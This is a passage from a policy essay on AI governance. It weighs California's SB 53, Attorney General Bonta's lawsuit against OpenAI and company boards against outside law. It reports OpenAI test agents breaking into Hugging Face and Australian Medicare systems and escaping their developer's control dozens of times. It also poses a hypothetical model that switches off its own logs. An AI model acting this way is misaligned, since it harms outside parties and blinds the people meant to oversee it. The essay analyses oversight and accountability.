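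SB 53 probably didn't require OpenAI to report the breach. Nobody was hurt, and the damage was far below $1 billion. An incident also counts if a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring and this materially increases catastrophic risk, but that doesn't clearly describe an agent breaking into somebody else's website. Even if the incident had been reportable, OpenAI would have had to report it to California's emergency office, not the Australian government. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, has since asked experts whether the definition should include loss-of-control incidents such as the Hugging Face break-in, according to Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI “Kill Switch”* (2026).

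OpenAI deserves some credit here. The Australian government's own systems missed the intrusion, and the government found out because OpenAI searched the records of billions of test and training runs and reported what it found. *Albanese calls OpenAI agent’s Medicare breach ‘unacceptable’* (Jose and Thomas, 2026) reports that investigators would examine why the government's systems missed it.

### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

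California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, used a subpoena, a legal demand for information, to investigate the Hugging Face break-in rather than rely on what OpenAI volunteered. He served it around the end of September 2026, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). On 16 November he sued the company. The complaint alleges that OpenAI told his office it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026).

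A subpoena doesn't guarantee a full answer, but an attorney general who gets an incomplete one can go to a judge, while an ethics board can only complain or resign. California's complaint, as quoted in The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026), accuses OpenAI of replying with "just a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted messages. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with Bonta's office and that the lawsuit singles it out for a problem at every major AI lab, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). No court has ruled on the allegations.

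The lawsuit's two claims, unfair competition and public nuisance, come from general laws much older than SB 53. The state is asking for $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If the court counted 80 incidents, each defendant would owe $200,000. If it counted all of the more than 17,000 actions that the agents took against Hugging Face, each would owe more than $42.5 million. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct and a court order changing how the company works, which could matter much more than the penalties.

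Bonta also sued the OpenAI Foundation, whose safety committee had the authority to demand safer testing. If he wins, a judge may order changes that the committee could have required months earlier.

### The argument from profit

Two of the directors who fired Sam Altman in 2023, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, made the best-known case for outside law in The Economist in May 2024. They had joined OpenAI's board hoping that its unusual structure could be a model for others. They came to believe that self-governance "cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit incentives". Their argument goes roughly like this:

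1. Advanced AI could greatly help or harm people outside the company that builds it.
2. The choice that earns the company the most money isn't always the best one for those people.
3. When the two conflict, the people who stand to profit can resist the company's internal checks, which nobody outside can enforce.
4. OpenAI was as well placed as any company to govern itself, and its board still failed.
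5. So governments need to impose rules from outside.

The first two premises are hard to dispute. Australia had to deal with an intrusion that came from OpenAI's testing and had no share in the test's benefits. The third fits what happened in 2023, when staff and Microsoft made it practically impossible for the directors to keep Altman out. It fits OpenAI less well today, because California's attorney general can now enforce the safety committee's powers in court. But he gained that ability through an agreement he got by using his authority over charities, which supports the case for outside law.

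The fourth premise is the weakest. It rests on one company, as described by two former board members who lost a dispute there. A board that had explained the firing to its staff might have won. Two of their successors, Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, replied in the same magazine that they did not accept this account.

Toner and McCauley claimed only that self-governance isn't *reliable*. OpenAI's decision in September 2026 to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra is weak evidence against that claim, because a company that sometimes shows restraint may not do so when the stakes are highest. But law isn't perfectly reliable either, so the argument for outside law needs some reason to think that governments would do better.

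Toner and McCauley recognised this problem and warned of loopholes and of rules that protect big companies from smaller rivals. Profit also puts pressure on legislatures. California and New York both cut their planned maximum penalties by 90%, and OpenAI's president helped give $25 million to a group that fights strict AI regulation. Still, voters can remove lawmakers but not a company's directors.

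Law can also reduce the competitive pressure to release early. Suppose two rival developers each think their next model needs six more weeks of testing. If only one waits, it loses $200 million in sales to the other. If a law makes both wait, most customers will still be there six weeks later, and each company loses far less. A safety committee can delay only its own company's model, so it has to worry about the rival. This may be part of why leading developers backed the July statement on slowing AI development.

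### What insiders can do that regulators can't

The best argument for a company's own bodies is that they can act earlier. OpenAI staff traced suspicious activity to a test more than three weeks before the public heard about the Hugging Face break-in and about three months before Bonta's subpoena. They wrongly let the test continue. No regulator was in a position to make a better decision at the time, but a safety committee with its own engineers might have been if someone had told it. Insiders also know the systems, so they can spot an odd result that a regulator would miss in a long summary.

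A company's own bodies can also deal with harms that no law covers. Axon's ethics board advised against face recognition on police cameras in 2019, when police could legally use it in most of the United States. OpenAI's well-being council worried about users becoming emotionally dependent on an erotic chatbot. Such dependence could seriously harm many people, but it would be very hard to fit into SB 53's definition of a catastrophic risk. Legislators would probably need years to agree on a rule, and they might reasonably decide that the state shouldn't interfere in what adults read.

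None of this helps if the company ignores the warning, as Volkswagen's managers did.

### The limits of regulators

Regulators often lack expertise. California's incident reports go to an office that mostly plans for disasters such as wildfires and earthquakes. It will need people who can tell a harmless software fault from a model deliberately getting around its controls, and AI developers can pay those people far more than a state can. Regulators who depend on the companies to explain the technology may come to see its risks as the companies do, even if nobody offers them a bribe or a job.

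Outside law is also slow. Illinois will start requiring audits 18 months after the governor signed the law, and a developer could release several generations of models in that time. California sued almost four months after OpenAI disclosed the break-in, which is quick for a case of this size, but a judgment could take years.

Borders also limit what outside law can do. Australia could complain to Altman, but its officials had no power to inspect OpenAI's test systems in California. Australia does have laws against computer intrusion, and Maurice Chiodo, a mathematician at Cambridge University's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, told Jose and Thomas that governments should consider enforcing such laws before writing new ones. The advice is sensible, but a prosecutor may struggle to prove a crime if no human intended the break-in. Australia now plans to introduce an AI safety law in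 2027.

State law is also limited by federal authority. SB 53 doesn't count harm from the federal government's lawful activities as a catastrophic risk, and it doesn't apply where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract. It would therefore have been little use to the Google employees who opposed classified work for the Pentagon.

Finally, a regulator may tell the public very little of what it knows. California exempts incident reports, companies' assessments of internal risks and whistleblowers' reports from its public records law. From 2027 the state will publish yearly summaries that don't identify the companies. There are good security reasons for this secrecy, but readers may learn more about a particular developer from METR's review of Anthropic, even with its redactions, than from anything California publishes under SB 53.

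### Making the two work together

SB 53 could already give some legal force to a company's own bodies. Suppose a developer's framework promises that an outside evaluator will get the final version of each model 30 days before release, and that a safety committee must then approve it. Managers fall behind schedule and skip both steps. Before SB 53, the evaluator could have complained and the committee's members could have resigned. Now the attorney general can also sue the company for breaking its own framework. The $1 million penalty may not deter anyone, but a lawsuit would let the state demand internal emails about why managers skipped the steps.

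This works only if a company makes specific promises, and OpenAI's narrower framework shows why it might not. A legislature could solve the problem by setting a minimum, such as outside testing before every major release, and letting companies promise more.

Insiders can also make the law more effective. The tester in the invented case, who finds on a Thursday that a model due for release the following Tuesday switches off its own logs, could call the attorney general's office. SB 53 protects her if her job includes assessing such risks and she reasonably believes the danger is catastrophic. The attorney general would still find it very hard to stop the launch, because he would have only two working days to persuade a judge. A committee like OpenAI's could stop it over the weekend. If the committee did nothing, the state would know from her report exactly which test results to demand.

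SB 53 also helps information reach the board. It requires large developers to let covered employees report dangers anonymously inside the company, update those employees monthly on their reports, and share the reports with officers and directors at least quarterly. The company doesn't have to share a report with a director or officer accused in it. An employee director could be particularly useful because someone who knows the work is more likely to notice when managers have dismissed a serious warning with a weak explanation. Urgent reports would need to reach the board much faster than once a quarter, because AI development moves quickly.

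Newsom's experts were also due to advise, by 16 November, on putting state-approved verifiers permanently inside AI labs. METR's team at Anthropic has a similar position, but only because Anthropic invited it. A verifier placed there by law could stay even if the company disliked its findings. California would need to extend SB 53's whistleblower protection to employees who talk to the verifier. Otherwise they might be cautious, as OpenAI's staff now have reason to be with METR.
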